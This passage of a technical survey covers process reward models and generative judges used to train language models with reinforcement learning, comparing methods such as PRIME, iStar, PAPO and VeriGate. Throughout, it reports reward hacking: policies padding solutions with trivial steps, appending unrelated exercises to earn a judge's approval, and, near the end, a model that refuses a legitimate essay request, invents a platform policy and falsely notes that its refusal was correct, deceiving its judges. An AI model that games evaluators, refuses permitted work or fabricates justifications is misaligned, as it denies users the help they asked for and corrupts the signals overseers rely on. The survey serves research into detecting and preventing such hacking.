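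The labels determine only a solution's total reward, and the PRM divides that total among the tokens based on what it has learned from other solutions. Jia and colleagues' method similarly fits step rewards to a known sum. The answer check's false positives also carry over to the PRM. The mask solution with "two days in a day" has the right answer, so the PRM learns to raise its total reward even though the solution contains nonsense.

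A training step has four stages:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and the answer check marks them.
2. A filter removes problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
3. The PRM scores every token of the remaining solutions and then learns from their marks.
4. The policy learns from an advantage that combines the token rewards with the answer check.

For token $t$ of solution $i$, the advantage is

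$$A^i_t = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t}\big[r_\phi(y^i_s) - \bar r_\phi^{\,-i}\big] + \big[r_o(y^i) - \bar r_o^{\,-i}\big],$$

where $r_o$ is the answer check's reward, $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and a bar marks an average over the other solutions to the same problem. The PRM, the reference model and the policy all start as copies of one fine-tuned model, so every token reward is zero at first.

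To test whether updating matters, the team compared three PRMs. One was the copy of the policy just described. The other two started from a PRM already trained on 500,000 extra solutions by Llama and Qwen models. The team froze one and kept updating the other. During each run, they paired right and wrong rollouts and counted how often the PRM gave the right one the higher total. The frozen PRM's accuracy started high and gradually declined, while both updated PRMs improved. The paper gives these results in a plot, not a table, and all three curves lie between about 50% and 75%.

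This is more direct evidence of a PRM going stale than the experiments with frozen PRMs, although it concerns final answers, not steps. The updated PRMs also scored improving policies and became more accurate, which counts against the alternative explanation that the remaining wrong solutions become harder to recognize as a policy improves.

The policy did better on the tests with the updated PRM than with the frozen one, and better still with the PRM that began as a copy of the policy. Cui and colleagues suspect that this third PRM helped more because it had learned only from the policy's own rollouts. Updating the PRM on each batch before scoring that batch made it more accurate but left the policy's training reward about the same.

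### Step rewards for agents

An agent's trajectory can run to many turns, and a reward for every token adds noise over such a length. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, therefore gave one reward per turn, covering the agent's reasoning and the action that follows. Their method, iStar, keeps PRIME's log ratio but replaces the fixed reference model with the policy's previous version:

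$$r_t = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)\big],$$

where $h_t$ is the task together with what the agent has observed so far, and $a_t$ is its turn. A turn earns a positive reward if the PRM considers it more likely than the previous policy did. The PRM learns from pairs of trajectories, one better and one worse, using the DPO loss. Training then normalizes the step rewards and the outcome rewards separately and adds the two advantages.

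The team tested iStar on WebShop, where an agent must find and buy a product that fits an instruction, and on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In both, the environment's success signal keeps the PRM tied to the task. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, iStar averaged 86.5% success on WebShop over three runs, compared with 81.5% for PRIME.

Single-run ablations suggest that iStar works better when it scores turns rather than tokens. Scoring tokens lowered WebShop success from 89.1% to 82.0%, and adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages lowered it to 81.3%. VisualSokoban has built-in step rewards that are correct by definition, but training with them gave 87.5% success, compared with 93.0% for iStar's learned step rewards and 85.9% for outcome rewards alone.

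Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, used a method called AgentPRM, which retrains the PRM in rounds, on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In each round, the current policy played 10,000 games. The label for an action in a given situation was the average result of all the stored games that included it. A new PRM learned these labels, and the policy then trained against it with online DPO. A penalty kept the policy close to the version that had played the games, because the PRM had been trained only on that version's behaviour.

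Success on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% before training to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. Success levelled off within each round, and training with the next PRM raised it further. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had extrapolated their curve to predict a gain from retraining. These results match the direction of that prediction, though Choudhury did not measure KL divergence.

The first round also plateaued partly because the policy needed more varied experience. Choudhury repeated that round with the same starting policy and PRM, but started half of the training episodes from situations in an expert's games. Success peaked at 82% instead of 73.9%. Adding a prompt that told the agent to try different strategies raised the peak to 84%. The first PRM was evidently still useful after the original policy had stopped improving.

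When the PRM is retrained in rounds, the policy can also hack the reward within a round. In one long run against a single PRM, success fell from 82% to 70% after step 400 while the PRM's score kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect this by training several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one. Their scores all rose together, and the decline showed only in the game's own success signal.

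### RL Tango: a judge that trains alongside the policy

*RL Tango* (2025) applies the same idea to a generative judge. For each solution, the judge writes an assessment, marks every step correct or incorrect, and gives a final verdict. In a solution with $K$ steps, the policy receives $+1/K$ for each step marked correct and $-1/K$ for each step marked incorrect. The policy's advantage is a weighted mix of these step rewards and the answer check. Training alternates between the policy and the judge. The judge receives a reward of 1 when its final verdict agrees with the answer check, plus a bonus for following the required format. Its training requires no step labels.

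At first, the judge learned to call every solution incorrect, because most early solutions were wrong and that verdict usually earned the reward. The remedy was to weight each solution by the inverse square root of the number of solutions in its group, right or wrong. In a batch with 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, each right one then counts three times as much as each wrong one.

The full method raised accuracy by an average of 25.5% on five competition-maths benchmarks and 7.3% on four reasoning tasks outside maths, compared with training on answer checks alone. These are relative gains, which a few more correct answers can inflate when scores are low. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where accuracy doubled, but that benchmark has only 30 problems.

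The answer check constrains the judge's final verdict but not its verdicts on steps. In the mask problem, the judge is rewarded for approving the solution, whether it marks "two days in a day" correct or incorrect. The step verdicts improve only if checking steps carefully helps the judge predict the outcome. That seems to have happened here, since the trained 7-billion-parameter judge located errors in olympiad-level solutions better than Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. But in a similar experiment by Fan and colleagues, an older 7-billion-parameter judge became worse at locating errors as its final verdicts improved.

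*RL Tango* also argues that the randomness of sampled verdicts protects against reward hacking, but randomness does not protect against a phrase that misleads the judge in every sample.

Dividing by $K$ is supposed to remove any preference for long or short solutions, but the later normalization reintroduces one. Suppose a group has a three-step solution and a six-step solution, and the judge marks every step correct. The pooled mean is 0.222 and the standard deviation is 0.079, so the normalized rewards sum to +4.2 for the short solution and −4.2 for the long one. If it marks every step incorrect, the signs reverse and the longer solution scores higher.

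### PROGRS: centering the scores of wrong answers

A frozen PRM can do less damage if the answer check limits its influence. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, were concerned about fluent solutions that reach a wrong answer but still get a high PRM score. In one of their examples, the task is to find the maximum of a fraction in four variables. The solution assumes that all four are equal, reasons neatly from there and gets 3/4, which is wrong, but the PRM gave it a score of 0.736.

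Their method, PROGRS, first turns the step scores into one score $S_i$ per solution. It averages them over groups of three steps and reduces the result when the scores within a group jump around. For example, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 have an average of 0.67 but contribute only 0.42. It then subtracts from each wrong solution the average score of all the wrong solutions to that problem, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$, and adds the result to the usual advantage:

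$$\tilde S_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right}\\ S_i - \mu_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases} \qquad A_i = A_i^{\text{check}} + \lambda \tilde S_i .$$

In the example, the wrong solutions averaged 0.643, so the bonus shrinks from 0.736 to 0.093. The PRM can still rank the wrong solutions, but it can't raise their average reward.

The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using answer checks alone. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with eight rollouts per problem:

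| Reward | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 68.4% | 30.7% |
| PROGRS | 74.9% | 35.6% |
| PROGRS without centering | 67.8% | 32.2% |
| PROGRS without the penalty for jumps | 71.8% | 32.5% |

Centering in PROGRS gives more weight to the answer check, although the paper explains it as a way to reduce noise without changing the average update. Subtracting the same number from every solution would leave the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible solutions sum to 1 and equal pushes on them cancel out. PROGRS subtracts $\lambda\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ only from the wrong solutions, which makes the right ones more likely. On average, this has roughly the same effect as adding $\lambda\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ to the right ones.

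One of the team's comparisons fits this reading. With four rollouts per problem, subtracting the group's average from all solutions, right and wrong, gave 63.8% on MATH-500, while PROGRS reached 74.1%. Directly increasing the weight of the answer check might therefore achieve part of the gain, but none of the alternatives they compared does this.

The advantage was less consistent with a 7-billion-parameter policy. PROGRS with eight rollouts had the best results on three of the six benchmarks, including 81.5% on MATH-500. An answer-check baseline did better on the other three, including AMC problems, where it scored 66.0% and PROGRS scored 57.0%.

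### VeriGate: using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

When all the solutions sampled for a problem are wrong, GRPO can't learn from the answer check. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this happened on 45.6% of the MATH training problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through them. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) used a frozen PRM for these problems only. Problems with both right and wrong solutions received the ordinary GRPO update.

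For a group of wrong answers, VeriGate adds up the PRM's scores from each step to the end of the solution, which gives the future-cumulated reward, and then normalizes these sums across the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}.$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in solution $i$, $S_i$ is the number of steps, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the sums in the group. *DeepSeekMath* instead normalizes the scores before adding them up.

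The paper proves that the advantages stay the same if all the sums for a problem shift by the same amount or grow by the same factor, so a habit that raises them all uniformly isn't rewarded. The proof doesn't cover padding, because an extra step raises the sums only in the solution that contains it. Suppose the PRM gives 0.5 to every step of two wrong solutions, one with three steps and the other with six. The first step gets an advantage of +1.84 in the longer solution and 0 in the shorter one, while the last step of each gets −1.22. The update therefore favours a long solution and discourages finishing it.

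The ablations show how much the method depends on the gate, the rule that restricts when the PRM applies. These are averages over six maths benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer check only, Dr. GRPO (a corrected variant) | 26.6% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |
| VeriGate without adding up future scores | 25.3% |
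| VeriGate without the gate, so PRM only | 21.7% |
| Product of the step scores, PRM only | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, with the gate | 26.7% |

Adding the gate to the crude product of step scores improved it by almost 17 points, and the gated version differed from the full VeriGate method by only 1.1 points. The gate's answer check therefore provides most of the protection, and the formula for step rewards matters less.

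The paper's headline gains of about 20% for this policy and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one are averages of relative improvements. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. More than two-thirds of the smaller policy's 3.0-point gain comes from AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, achieved more than half of that 3.0-point gain.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang also tested for reward hacking by scoring the solutions with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd. Solutions from a policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 on the training PRM but only 0.03 on Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's averages were 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests that it exploited the training PRM's peculiarities much less. However, right answers were about equally rare in both sets, at 1.7% and 1.6%.

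### How much the answer check contributes

The comparisons with answer-check baselines give a rough estimate of how much the step rewards add. The conditional reward model in the table, by Zhang, Shan and colleagues, estimates at each step the probability that the solution has just gone irreparably wrong.

| Method and test | Answer check only | With step rewards | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
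| PRIME, seven maths and coding benchmarks | 36.9% | 41.0% | 4.1 |
| PRIME, in Zhang, Shan and colleagues' comparison, six maths benchmarks | 43.7% | 44.5% | 0.9 |
| Conditional reward model, same comparison | 43.7% | 49.7% | 6.0 |
| iStar, WebShop | 77.4% | 86.5% | 9.1 |
| iStar, VisualSokoban | 86.3% | 91.7% | 5.4 |
| PROGRS, 1.5B policy, six maths benchmarks | 30.7% | 35.6% | 4.9 |
| VeriGate, 1.5B policy, six maths benchmarks | 24.8% | 27.8% | 3.0 |
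| VeriGate, 7B policy, six maths benchmarks | 42.0% | 43.6% | 1.6 |

In the papers that report the policy's score before reinforcement learning, the answer check accounts for most of the improvement. PRIME's policy started at an average of 28.8% and gained 12.2 points by step 240, 8.1 of them from the answer check alone. On WebShop, the policy's success rate started at 21.5% and rose 65 points, 55.9 of them from outcome rewards. On VisualSokoban, it started at 14.1% and rose 77.6 points, 72.2 of them from outcome rewards.

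PRIME's gain also varies with the setup. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, it was 4.1 points with RLOO and between 1.7 and 3.6 points with three other algorithms. It almost disappeared in the other team's comparison. PRIME's speed advantage was clearer, as it needed only 40% as many steps as the answer check alone to reach the same training reward.

PRIME, iStar and *RL Tango* derive their step rewards from outcomes. These rewards add no new information about which solutions are right, so any gain has to come from dividing credit better within each solution. PROGRS and VeriGate add outside information through a PRM trained on step labels, but they restrict its use because it is less reliable than the final-answer check.

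### Tasks without an answer check

PRIME cannot run without the answer check, and PROGRS and VeriGate need it to determine when to limit the PRM. The conditional reward model can be used without it. A policy trained on that model's scores alone averaged 48.5% on the six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for training on the answer check alone and 49.7% for training on both. Much of the lead over the answer check alone comes from AIME 2024, where the policy trained on the model's scores solved 43.3% of the problems against 30.0%, a difference of four problems out of 30.

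The reward model still depended on known answers for its training, because it learned from Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels. Once trained, it could score solutions to new problems without their answers. This is useful when a developer has many problems but few answers, and less useful in a field where nobody can check any answers automatically.

Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, replaces outcomes with expert demonstrations. It trains the PRM to distinguish an expert's actions in ALFWorld from those of the policy and all its earlier versions. With 10,000 expert demonstrations and no success signal, the policy's success rate rose from 64.9% to 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. The expert reached 91.0%, and a policy trained only to imitate the demonstrations reached 63.4%. The demonstrations keep the PRM from drifting, but the method treats whatever the expert does as good behaviour,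 so it cannot recognize a better solution than the expert's.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a written reference solution as the outside source. One model alters correct steps to make them wrong and earns a reward when the PRM misses the error, while the PRM is trained to catch it. A program decides whether an altered step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference, so it could count a valid alternative as an error. When the resulting PRM guided fixed models at test time, accuracy was an average of 3.4 points higher than with the strongest competing PRM. This result measures the PRM's value as a selector, not as a reward in training.

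iStar has the weakest outside source in SOTOPIA, where agents pursue private goals in conversation and no rule can determine who succeeded. The method counted a trajectory as good if its rating for goal completion was above 6 out of 10. On hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the conversation partner, a Llama policy scored 7.16 with iStar and 6.68 with GRPO alone. The paper describes this difference of 0.48 points as a 48% improvement, but it is about 7%. The test scores were also ratings, given by GPT-4o, so they can't distinguish a policy that got better at reaching its goals from one that learned to impress a rater.

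## Training experiments with a generative judge

Some policies trained against a frozen PRM learned to answer maths problems with "Thank you". A generative judge should give that answer no reward, because it reads the finished solution and writes an assessment before its verdict. In several training runs, however, policies raised a judge's score in other ways without solving the problem.

### Answering a different problem

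In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 maths problems. In one run, the only reward came from a prompted judge, GPT-OSS-20B, which received the problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution. It wrote an analysis and then gave the policy's solution 1 if it was completely correct, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had fatal ones. This scorer is a generative judge that gives one score per solution, although the paper calls it a rubric-based PRM.

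Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 32.8% to 44.0% by step 300. The solutions then grew much longer, and by about step 600 accuracy had fallen to 29.6%. Within another 100 steps, accuracy was down to 2.4%, while the judge's average score rose to its maximum of 1.

At step 1,000, the policy trained on the judge was asked to find all positive integers $n$ such that $n^2+1$ divides $n!+1$. In all three samples, it began sensibly and worked on the problem for 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. It then switched to the same unrelated exercise, finding the $t$ that makes the vectors $(t, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$ perpendicular, and gave that exercise's answer, 2. The right answer was $n=1$, which a policy trained on answer checks found in all three of its samples. On an easier problem, the policy trained on the judge was still right in all three samples, so it seems to have switched to the unrelated exercise when it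 was stuck.

Tan and colleagues propose a feedback loop. On a hard problem, the judge gives most solutions 0, so a long, wrong solution that gets 0.5 can receive a large positive advantage. The policy then writes more such solutions, and the judge wrongly accepts more of them. Length rose before accuracy collapsed, which is consistent with this loop, but the team did not test it directly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed suited to such a test. It plants known biases in a judge to study how they trigger hacking during training.

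A test on fixed data did little to predict the collapse. Human raters applied the same rubric to 500 solutions by the untrained policy and agreed with the judge on 91.2%. Agreement was 94.6% on the 332 solutions with correct answers, which implies about 85% on the other 168. The judge was therefore less reliable on wrong solutions, where false positives can start the loop. The sample also came from a policy that had not yet learned to write filler.

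Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM* (first titled *SPARK*), encountered a similar exploit with a judge trained to grade solutions. To make the training data, they had Qwen3-32B write 16 separate checks of each solution, took a majority vote on every step, and kept one check that matched the majority on all steps. This required neither human labels nor known answers. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these checks to explain and mark each step before giving a final verdict on the answer. The simplest version of the reward used only the final verdict.

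In early runs, the score reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps and test accuracy dropped to nearly zero. One problem was to find how many minutes a nine-kilometre walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The right answer is 204, but the policy answered 2.5, a walking speed from the middle of the calculation. It then appended a new exercise, multiplying the matrix $(-1 \;\; 10)$ by $-\tfrac12$, solved it correctly, and received a score of 1 from the judge.

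A format rule stopped this by giving a solution no reward unless it had exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result and no text after the answer. The rule might not have caught the filler in the GPT-OSS-20B run, because that policy moved on to the other exercise before answering the original problem, so its response could have contained only one answer.

### A judge that did better than the answer check

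With the format rule in place, training on the judge's verdict was stable. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first fine-tuned to write solutions with marked steps. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, measured with the policy's most probable answer and with 16 random samples per problem:

| Reward | Most probable answer | Average of 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5% | 34.6% |
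| Answer check | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Judge that marks steps without explanations | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| Judge that explains each mark | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The averages over 16 samples are more reliable because two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. These averages show about the same lead for the judge that explains its marks. This judge may have trained a better policy because it can reject right answers that rest on bad reasoning, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

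The two judges were trained on the same checks, one with the written explanations and one without. The judge that explains its marks was slightly less accurate on ProcessBench (an F1 of 65.7 against 67.5) but produced a better policy when used for training, so accuracy on fixed data again did not predict which judge would be more useful as a reward.

Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward that needs no judge, the majority vote among the policy's own 16 answers. It matched the answer check at first but collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

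### Trivial steps, and solutions with only one step

The run that reached 47.4% ignored the judge's marks for individual steps. When the team added those marks to the reward, policies found two more exploits. One formula combined the share of steps marked correct with the final verdict:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where the judge marks $k$ of $n$ steps correct and $y$ is 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

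Take the wrong solution to the face-mask problem that doubles the total once too often and answers 24. Suppose the judge marks everything accurately:

| Version | Steps marked correct | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original three steps | 2 of 3 | 0.27 |
| First step split into five ("He goes out", "He does so three times a day", and so on) | 6 of 7 | 0.34 |
| The same, with ten more restatements of the problem | 16 of 17 | 0.38 |

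The mistake is still there, but its weight in the score falls each time. If the other seven solutions in the group score 0.27, even the smaller of these gains gives the padded solution the same advantage of +2.65 as before.

The policy learned to do this in training. When asked for the bases $b$ in which 17 divides 97, it wrote a solution with 19 steps at training step 80 and one with 39 steps at training step 270. One of the 39 was "The notation $17_b$ represents a number in base $b$." This formula gave the worst results of the four that the team compared.

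A formula called Selective Advantage gave the best results. It computes an advantage from the final verdict, then sets it to zero for steps marked wrong in a solution with a positive advantage and for steps marked correct in a solution with a negative one. Without a step penalty, however, solutions kept getting longer, and the judge marked few steps wrong in the longest ones. As a result, most steps in a rejected long solution got zero instead of a negative advantage.

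The *RL Tango* formula led to the opposite exploit because it favours solutions with fewer steps when the judge approves every step. The policy put its whole solution into a single step, which earned a reward of 1, while each of ten approved steps would have earned 0.1.

Step penalties countered both problems. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was then 44.0% with Selective Advantage and 41.2% with the *RL Tango* formula, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. Step marks can therefore help, but only with rules about how the policy divides its work. Better written reasoning from the judge wouldn't remove the need for those rules, because even a perfect judge would mark trivial true steps correct.

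### A requirement that the judge didn't enforce

In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) wanted to train policies on problems without known answers. (Their method is unrelated to the PRISM that retrains PRMs on pairs of steps.) They used GenPRM-7B, the judge that accepted the fewest wrong steps in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison. It wrote a verdict on each paragraph of a solution and one on the whole solution. The reward was the harmonic mean of the lowest paragraph score and the overall score, so it was low if either score was low.

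The team trained Qwen2.5-3B on this reward for 300 steps. Measured accuracy rose at first and then dropped suddenly, while the judge's score continued to rise. The solutions didn't get longer, which rules out padding. The policy had stopped putting its final answer in the box the instructions required, and the program that measured accuracy counted every answer without a box as wrong. Some of the drop was therefore due to formatting, and the reported accuracy can't show how much the reasoning changed.

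The remedy was to add a reward for self-certainty, which measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities are from being uniform. This encouraged the policy to keep boxing its answers. The team normalized the two rewards separately and added the resulting advantages:

| Policy | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | before training | 68.6% | 57.8% | 9.6% |
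| | answer check | 84.6% | 67.2% | 25.7% |
| | self-certainty only | 1.1% | 12.4% | 0.4% |
| | judge only | 74.6% | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| | judge + self-certainty | 82.3% | 63.6% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | before training | 57.1% | 61.4% | 12.1% |
| | answer check | 67.9% | 72.0% | 34.2% |
| | self-certainty only | 46.6% | 69.8% | 36.8% |
| | judge only | 51.4% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| | judge + self-certainty | 84.3% | 73.2% | 37.9% |

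With the judge alone, the larger policy scored lower after training than before on two of the three benchmarks. With the combined reward, the smaller policy scored nearly as well as it did with the answer check alone, and the larger policy scored higher on all three benchmarks, most clearly on GSM8K. But before training, the 7-billion-parameter policy had scored lower on GSM8K than the 3-billion-parameter one, which suggests that these figures partly measure formatting.

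Self-certainty alone was a much worse reward for the smaller policy, which learned to append unrelated questions to its solutions. This resembles the exploit in the *ScalePRM* runs, although no judge was involved here. A policy can evidently learn this habit because a judge approves of it or because easy material raises the policy's confidence.

### Letting the judge rank only the right answers

When answers are known, a judge can help by comparing solutions that get the same score from the answer check. In Tan and colleagues' run with answer checks alone, the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, as more groups contained only correct answers. Accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and fell to 43.0% by step 1,090.

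Multiplying the judge's score by the answer check gives every wrong answer 0, whatever the judge thinks of it. This prevented the collapse but raised the peak only to 46.7%. PAPO instead calculates two advantages and adds them. One compares the answer checks of all the solutions in the group, and the other compares the judge's scores of the right solutions only:

$$A_i = \frac{r^{\text{check}}_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \begin{cases}\dfrac{r^{\text{judge}}_i - \mu_{\text{right}}}{\sigma_{\text{right}}} & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

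Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the group, and $\mu_{\text{right}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{right}}$ are the same statistics for the right solutions. If fewer than two solutions are right, the judge's part is zero.

Consider eight solutions, four of them right, where the judge finds a flaw in one of the right ones:

| Solutions | Answer check | Judge | Advantage, multiplied | Advantage, PAPO |
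|---|---|---|---|---|
| three right and sound | 1 | 1 | +1.21 | +1.58 |
| one right but flawed | 1 | 0.5 | +0.13 | −0.73 |
| four wrong | 0 | not used | −0.94 | −1.00 |

With multiplication, the large reward gap between right and wrong answers inflates the standard deviation, so the judge's score has little effect and training still slightly reinforces the flawed solution. Training with PAPO discourages that solution.

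Tan and colleagues also attribute the weakness of multiplication to groups where every answer is right and the judge's scores are similar. Those groups can't explain the difference from PAPO, because the two formulas give identical advantages when every answer is right. The difference must come from groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

PAPO reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench and was still ahead at the end of the run. Normalizing the judge's scores over all eight solutions, with zeros for the wrong ones, gave 49.6%. Across five policies and six benchmarks, PAPO beat the matching answer-check baseline in 28 of 30 comparisons, each averaged over three training runs. Using a larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with a five-level rubric raised the OlympiadBench result to 54.7%, though the test doesn't separate the effects of the judge and the rubric.

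Any extra score would restore some signal to groups where every answer is right, so the team replaced the judge's scores with other numbers:

| Score used to rank right solutions | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| none (answer check only) | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| judge | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| random, three levels | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| length of the solution | 47.0% | 40.5% |

These are separate, matched runs, so their peaks differ slightly from those above. Random scores hurt performance, probably because PAPO gives them as much weight as the answer check. The gain therefore depends on what the judge can distinguish.

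The policy can still learn to raise its score from the judge, but only through solutions with correct answers. PAPO's solutions grew to about 4,600 tokens. On problems that both policies solved, 47.7% of PAPO's solutions included an explicit check of the result, compared with 22.7% for the policy trained on answer checks. Accuracy also rose, so the judge's preferences seem to have done little harm here.

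He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, also restrict what a judge can reward, but they use it inside each solution. Their method, TP-GRPO, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 under the title *Smarter Not Harder*. It is meant for policies that write long exploratory reasoning followed by a short answer section. The judge, a prompted Qwen3-32B, doesn't have to solve the problem:

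- In a right solution, it looks for places where the policy noticed its own mistake, for example by writing "wait". It then traces the mistake to its source and marks the steps in between.
- In a wrong solution, it finds the parts of the reasoning that reappear in the answer section. Those parts must have led to the wrong answer, so they take the blame.

The method merges neighbouring steps with the same label into one "thought". Each thought gets one reward, so repeating a good step earns nothing extra. The rewards are arranged so that the advantages come out as follows:

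| | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Right solution, sound thought | same as under the answer check |
| Right solution, mistaken thought | answer-check advantage minus $\alpha$ × the group's accuracy |
| Wrong solution, thought used in the answer | same as under the answer check |
| Wrong solution, any other thought | 0 |

Suppose half of the solutions in a group are right and $\alpha$ is 0.5 (an invented value). In a right solution, sound thoughts then get +1 and mistaken ones get +0.75. If every solution in the group is right, sound thoughts get 0 and mistaken ones get −0.5, so the policy can still learn to avoid mistaken thoughts. The judge can never raise a thought in a right solution above what the answer check gives it.

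Training with the generative judge raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average on five benchmarks from 48.1% to 50.1% after 140 updates. Training on answer checks alone raised it to 49.6% after 850 updates. A 7-billion-parameter policy started at 63.8% and reached 67.2% after 214 updates with the judge, compared with 65.3% after 400 updates with answer checks alone. Weaker judges worked almost as well, probably because they only had to follow the reasoning. On four benchmarks, the smaller policy averaged 51.6% with the 32-billion-parameter judge and 51.3% with a 4-billion-parameter one.

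The saving in training data is less certain than these update counts suggest, because the team discarded solutions that received no step rewards and didn't count them. The runs are also too short to test for reward hacking. The 140 updates used 5,600 solutions, whereas the policy trained on GPT-OSS-20B's scores alone had written about 307,000 by step 300, when its solutions started to lengthen. He, Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's marks for individual steps are unstable.

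### Judges that think before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of judges with and without written reasoning. It covers general requests, such as essays, and the judge scores each whole response from 0 to 9. Liu, Yu and colleagues followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton and treated the scores of a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as ground truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those scores, then trained three policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

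Non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then practised with reinforcement learning. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b is on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Judge | Agreement | gpt-oss-120b's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| non-reasoning, 14B, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
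| reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| reasoning, 4B, imitation and reinforcement learning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| reasoning, 8B, imitation and reinforcement learning | 89.3 | kept rising |

Every non-reasoning judge led to reward hacking. Larger judges delayed it and allowed a higher peak. A KL divergence penalty did not prevent it. With the imitating judges, gpt-oss-120b's score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose quickly.

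When the team read the responses behind that late rise, they found that one trained model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing what users asked. When asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed, it refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, followed by a note that the response had correctly refused. Finally, it invented a policy prohibiting essays on this subject. gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real, wrote that there was "no adversarial content" and gave the response a score of 9. The model used this strategy in all of the more than 100 responses the team inspected.

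The judge's prompt already contained rules against such tricks, because the team had seen similar ones in preliminary runs. Further changes to the prompt didn't help. The strategy also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this policy's responses over the baseline's about 90% of the time, which ranked the policy above Gemini 2.5.

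Written reasoning alone can't explain why the imitating judges behaved differently, because the judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone were hacked in the usual way. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with short stories, policies trained with reasoning judges that had learned by reinforcement learning also peaked and then declined. Accuracy can't explain the difference either, because the 4-billion-parameter imitating judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b less than the 14-billion-parameter judge with written criteria did. A likely reason is that a judge that copies another model's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a text that misleads one misleads both. Liu, Yu and colleagues did not test this, and GPT-4.1's verdicts suggest that these weaknesses are fairly common among language models.

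Judges that wrote about 40 tokens of reasoning before scoring led to more severe reward hacking than those that wrote 200. Policies trained with judges that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens received the highest scores from gpt-oss-120b, but given how one of those policies got its scores, this is not evidence that longer reasoning by the judge produces better responses.

### Whether written reasoning prevents reward hacking

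Written reasoning doesn't prevent reward hacking, and the evidence that it delays hacking is mixed. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments with their smallest judges (1.7 billion parameters), policies trained on the reasoning version reached a higher peak and lost less afterwards. Rahman and colleagues found the opposite before they introduced the format rule. Their judges that went through the steps gave maximum scores within 100 training steps, while one that answered only "Yes" or "No" lasted until about training step 400.

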